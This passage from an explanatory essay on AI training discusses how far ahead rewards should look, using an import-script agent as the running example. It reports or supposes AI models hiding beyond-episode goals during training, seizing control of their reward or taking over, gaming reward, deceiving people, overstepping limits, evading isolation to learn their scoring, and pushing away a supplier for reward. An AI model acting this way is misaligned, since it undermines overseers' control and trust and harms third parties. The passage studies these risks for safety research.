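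Carlsmith sees reasons to expect models to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if no one tries to produce them. Goals don't normally come with a time limit, so a model that learns to want a mathematics problem solved may still want it solved after the episode ends. Models may also measure time in steps or words, so a limit learned in training may not correspond to any particular period of calendar time. And a model that starts with a disordered set of habits might reflect on them and settle on a goal with no time limit.

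However, any goal that leads the model to give up reward within the episode lowers its score. Developers can exploit this by offering the model a later benefit in exchange for reward within the episode, and penalising it for accepting. For the import agent, the trade might be a change that slows the next 50 imports and speeds up all later ones. This should work while the model knows little about its own training, but once it understands its situation, a model with the longer-term goal could refuse the trade to keep that goal. The method also has a drawback here, because a company with 500 imports still to come would want the agent to accept.

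It is less clear what happens when developers try to train for long-term results. Carlsmith considers two ways of doing it:

- **Long episodes.** A model scored on results a month later gets no direct pressure to care about the year after. But it gets practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which would be useful to a schemer, and it could gain from seizing control of its reward within the month. Carlsmith thinks beyond-episode goals become at least somewhat more likely, and admits that part of this is a hazy intuition.
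- **Short episodes with long-term judgements.** An overseer rewards the model straight away for actions that seem likely to raise profit next year. The model may learn to please the overseer. If it learns to want next year's profit instead, the developers have given it a beyond-episode goal on purpose.

MONA is close to the second approach, so it could still teach the agent to care about later imports. Carlsmith adds that rewarding judgements rather than results may give the overseer less control over which long-term goal the model learns. An overseer might see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to others, which a reward based on the actual outcome could reflect.

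### Models that want reward

Some researchers worry about a narrower possibility, that a model might come to want reward itself. A 2026 analysis distinguishes such models by how widely they define the reward they want. An on-episode reward seeker cares only about reward in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker wants high reward for a larger group, such as every copy with the same weights. The wider aim could come from text that treats an AI system as a single character, or from training that gives all copies a shared identity.

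When episodes affect each other, training works against the aim of getting reward beyond one's own episode. Suppose several agents work on the same code and developers reward each one for its own subtask. An agent that stops to help another loses time on its own work, so training makes such help rarer. A beyond-episode reward seeker would then either narrow its aim to its own episode or learn to hide the wider aim until training is over. Narrowing the aim may be fairly easy, because the two aims differ only in scope.

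The analysis tentatively assigns a relative likelihood of 55% to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward seekers that protect their aim during training, and 20% to beyond-episode reward seekers that do not. These figures apply to near-future systems and do not measure how likely a model is to seek reward at all. They rest partly on a guess that training episodes will soon interact more than they do now.

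The same pressure applies to the import repair, which helps whichever agents run the later imports. If developers reward each import separately, they discourage the repair along with any concern for other copies' reward. If they credit the repair, they remove some of the pressure against beyond-episode reward seeking. An agent that repairs the script without being rewarded for it may want to help the company, or it may want other copies to score well. Developers could try to tell these motives apart by giving the agent a chance to improve the recorded times without making any import faster.

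The distinction matters because episode length limits what a reward seeker can do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that one episode can span separate conversations if they share a reward. An agent that expects its reward after one short task has little time to seize control. If it regards a whole deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a more plausible way to get reward. On-episode reward seekers are also easier to notice, because developers could openly offer an agent control of its own reward inside a sealed system. An on-episode reward seeker that believed the offer should accept, even knowing that the developers might withdraw that control afterwards.

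However, a model's short-term aims may not stay short-term. Redwood Research argues that even a small long-term aim could win out as a model reflects, because an aim confined to the current reward gives the model less reason to shape its future motives.

Some evidence suggests that training makes models more sensitive to what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader preferred a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. They then measured how far the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's preferences. Across checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included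 no safety training, this gap tended to grow, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small. In two tests of honesty, the later checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more than the earlier one's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

In a check of the method, a model trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. But the method does not show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or how far ahead the model looks.

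There is less evidence of long-range aims in ordinary use. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. However, it knew of no egregious acts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described agents that were supposed to be isolated but used a shared channel, apparently to learn how they were scored.

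### How far ahead the reward should look

One response is to reward agents only over short periods and leave long-term planning to people. Carlsmith argues that this could work even for ambitious goals, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. An AI that optimises only for immediate approval could propose each step, and if the person can tell good steps from bad ones, the AI's best strategy is to propose good ones. Similarly, an agent could propose repairs and a maintainer could decide which were worth making. Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard to check, and that developers may train long-horizon agents anyway because they are more competitive.

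The opposing argument is that useful agents must consider later effects. Carlsmith points out that even ordinary safety training requires this. A chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb whether it will go off tomorrow or in ten years. Likewise, a company does not want an import agent that ignores the year-end report. If agents need some concern for the future, a reward that counts 50 specific imports at least gives developers a known limit, unlike an instruction to reward whatever benefits the company in the long run.

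An agent scored only on its first 50 imports loses nothing if its script fails on the fifty-first, and it gains if postponing the failure until then saves time now. Extending the limit to 100 leaves the same incentive to postpone failures past the hundredth import.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes using short-term rewards to train forecasts of distant results. Each month, a model predicts what it will forecast a month later, and developers reward it for being close. They compare only the last forecast with the actual result. Like the temporal-difference methods described earlier, this passes information back one step at a time. For the import repair, a forecaster could estimate the total saving every week and receive each reward within a week.

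The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. The forecasts depend on a final measurement that nobody has tampered with. A forecast can also make itself true, for example if the company drops a file format because the model predicted that it would. Redwood Research warns in particular against training another agent to score well on the forecasts, since that agent could learn to manipulate the measurement they predict. Using the forecasts to reward the import agent would be training of this kind.

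The risk of long-range aims is supported mostly by argument, while the incentive to drive away the supplier follows directly from the reward. A shorter window reduces the risk more than it reduces the incentive. If developers counted only the next 20 imports, the repair would still save a net 20 minutes, enough to encourage it. But about two of the difficult supplier's files would be among those imports, so getting rid of the supplier would save 80 minutes. Requiring approval before the agent writes to suppliers would deal with that problem whether the window is long or short, and would leave the reward for the repair unchanged.
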